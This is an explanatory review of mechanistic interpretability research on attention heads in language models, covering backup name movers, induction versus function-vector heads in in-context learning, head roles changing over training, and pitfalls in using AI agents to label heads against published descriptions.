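An induction head can copy and also supply information that later heads use for something else. The vector it writes at the second "John" could raise the logit of "went" as the next word there, while later heads use the same vector to help choose the name after the final "to". Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's "mainline functionality" doesn't always describe everything it does. They didn't investigate how the induction heads encode the position of the first "John".

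Heads that take over after an ablation are called "backup name movers", but whether that name fits also depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names in more general text with nothing ablated, which makes "backup" the wrong description there. They don't say how often this happens.

Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names. They suggest that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the main name movers usually remove it before it reaches the backup heads. But the experiment also removed the effects of every head and MLP between the two groups, so it is a kind of ablation too. The observations on general text are better evidence that the backup heads also play a role in undamaged models.

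One head in GPT-2 Medium gives some support to the idea that heads can signal that a task is done. When Rushing and Nanda added the head's own output to its input, its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added. They also point to evidence against a general account of this kind, such as the anecdotal observation that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups.

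Sometimes a head's name describes a broader function than the evidence supports. In Chinchilla, the "correct letter" heads copy the label of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels A, B, C and D with random letters, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, and they didn't appear to help when the labels were numbers.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

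A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as pairs of opposites, without any change to its weights. Many researchers had thought that induction heads were mainly responsible for this. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested that view by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

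They identified the two types in different ways:

- **Induction heads:** They gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head scored highly if, at each token in the second copy, it attended to the token that had followed it in the first. They averaged the score over 1,000 sequences.
- **Function-vector heads:** They averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task, each with ten examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output. A head scored highly if this made the model predict the correct answer more strongly.

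The induction score measures only attention, whereas the function-vector score measures a total effect. Neither score measures a direct effect on the next token.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores were related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors.

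They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. They had not used these tasks to compute the function-vector scores for choosing heads. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which lowered it more than ablating random heads.

Some of the apparent effect of induction heads could have come from heads that scored highly as both induction and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, this time sparing the top 2% of one type when they ablated the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either type had a similar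 effect.

Ablation gave a different result on another measure, which earlier work had used as evidence that induction heads drive learning from examples. This measure compares a model's prediction loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, to show how much the extra context helps. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. So induction heads contribute to prediction in longer texts, even though larger models can do most of these example-based tasks without them.

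The comparison between the two types of head isn't completely even. Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads for their causal effect on learning from examples, then tested them on more tasks of that kind. They chose the induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens, which don't guarantee that the heads affect any prediction. The experiment shows that an induction-like attention pattern is a poor guide to which heads matter for these tasks. It is weaker evidence about how useful induction is as a mechanism, because a head's effect also depends on its output.

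Layer depth could also affect the comparison, because function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers. Yin and Steinhardt ran extra tests that ablated random heads in particular layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a similar control in its main comparison. It compares removing the 2% of heads in each layer that look most like induction heads with removing the same number of random heads from the same layer.

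### Heads that change during training

A head's function can also change as a model learns. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. Induction heads may have helped with these tasks early on, even if the finished models hardly rely on them.

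Many heads that were function-vector heads at the end of training had high induction scores early on, which later fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. A researcher who named these heads at an early checkpoint would probably have called them induction heads, and that name would have become less accurate as training continued.

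Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why some heads shift from induction to the function-vector mechanism during training. Heads may first learn induction as a simpler version of the function-vector mechanism and later replace it. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. They see a problem with the second explanation, since ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training. Neither explanation shows that function-vector heads need induction heads to develop. Testing that would require removing induction heads during training.

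### One head with several labels

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects published labels for heads in six earlier analyses. One analysis covers how LLaMA-7B completes prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the". It sorts the heads into four groups, and head 11.23 appears in three of them. One of these three groups gathers information about a single box, another finds the position of the correct box, and the third passes that position to the heads that fetch the object. Head 12.23 appears in two groups.

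A label may therefore apply to a head only at a particular token position. But head 11.23 has the same weights at every position, so its three labels could all describe one operation, such as moving information about box labels, that serves different purposes at different positions.

Conversely, roles that look different sometimes turn out to be the same function. In GPT-2 small, for example, copy suppression accounts for what head 10.7 does on both the names task and the fact task. Copy suppression doesn't explain all of the head's direct effect, so the head could still have other functions.

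We can't tell from these examples how many heads in a language model have several unrelated functions. The three roles of head 11.23 all come from one task, and the function-vector results cover a family of similar tasks. To find unrelated functions, researchers would have to study the same head on many kinds of ordinary text.

### Treating published labels as the correct answer

Researchers have started to use AI agents to work out what heads do, and they can check the agents' answers against published labels. Haklay and colleagues built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It could inspect attention patterns, read a head's output through the unembedding, and replace that output with the head's output on another prompt. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge which published description best matched each of the agent's explanations. The agent did fairly well, but Haklay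 and colleagues found several problems with testing agents this way.

Some of the published labels may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier analysis of the names task in Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit better on the original task, but an agent that accurately described the head's behaviour on ordinary text could lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

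Haklay and colleagues found similar problems in LLaMA-7B, where the earlier analysis labels 40 heads as "value fetchers" that attend to the correct object and copy it. They tested these heads on 500 examples, measuring how often each head attended most to the correct object, how often its output most favoured a wrong object from the prompt, and how often replacing its output made the correct object more likely. Some heads didn't match the label. For instance, a head that attended to the correct object and suppressed it would pass the attention test but fail the replacement test.

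An agent can also give the published answer without discovering it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the names task, it recalled the published groups of heads and many of their exact locations without running any experiments. It didn't recognise the box task, but it often guessed a process close to the published one.

GPT-5 also described the names task from memory, but made mistakes. It said that head 10.7 lowers the logit of "John", whereas Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the logit of "Mary". It also said that the S-inhibition heads directly lower the logit of "John", although their main role is to change where the name movers attend. In both cases, GPT-5 gave the head the direct effect that its name suggests. These mistakes may not have affected the scores, because GPT-5 was given the published descriptions when it judged the agent's explanations.

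Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the names task changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Below that level, the agent may have used memory to fill gaps, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

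An agent's description can also match a published label even when the agent has misunderstood how the model works. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9, a name mover, "identifies and promotes human names as recipients". The head does promote the name it attends to, but earlier heads largely determine which name that is. The agent's description attributes this selection to head 9.9, yet a judge could reasonably match it to "name mover".

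Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test whether two heads do the same job without relying on published descriptions. They swap the heads' QK weights, then separately swap their OV weights, and measure how much each swap changes the model's predictions. The changes should be small if the heads do the same job. The researchers then score how well a grouping of heads keeps similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18.

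The published groups therefore capture some real similarities, although the low scores suggest that many heads don't fit well into them. The test averages the effects of the QK and OV swaps, so it can hide cases where two heads attend alike but write different things. Two heads that hardly affect the prediction will also look interchangeable, whatever their functions, because swapping their weights changes little.
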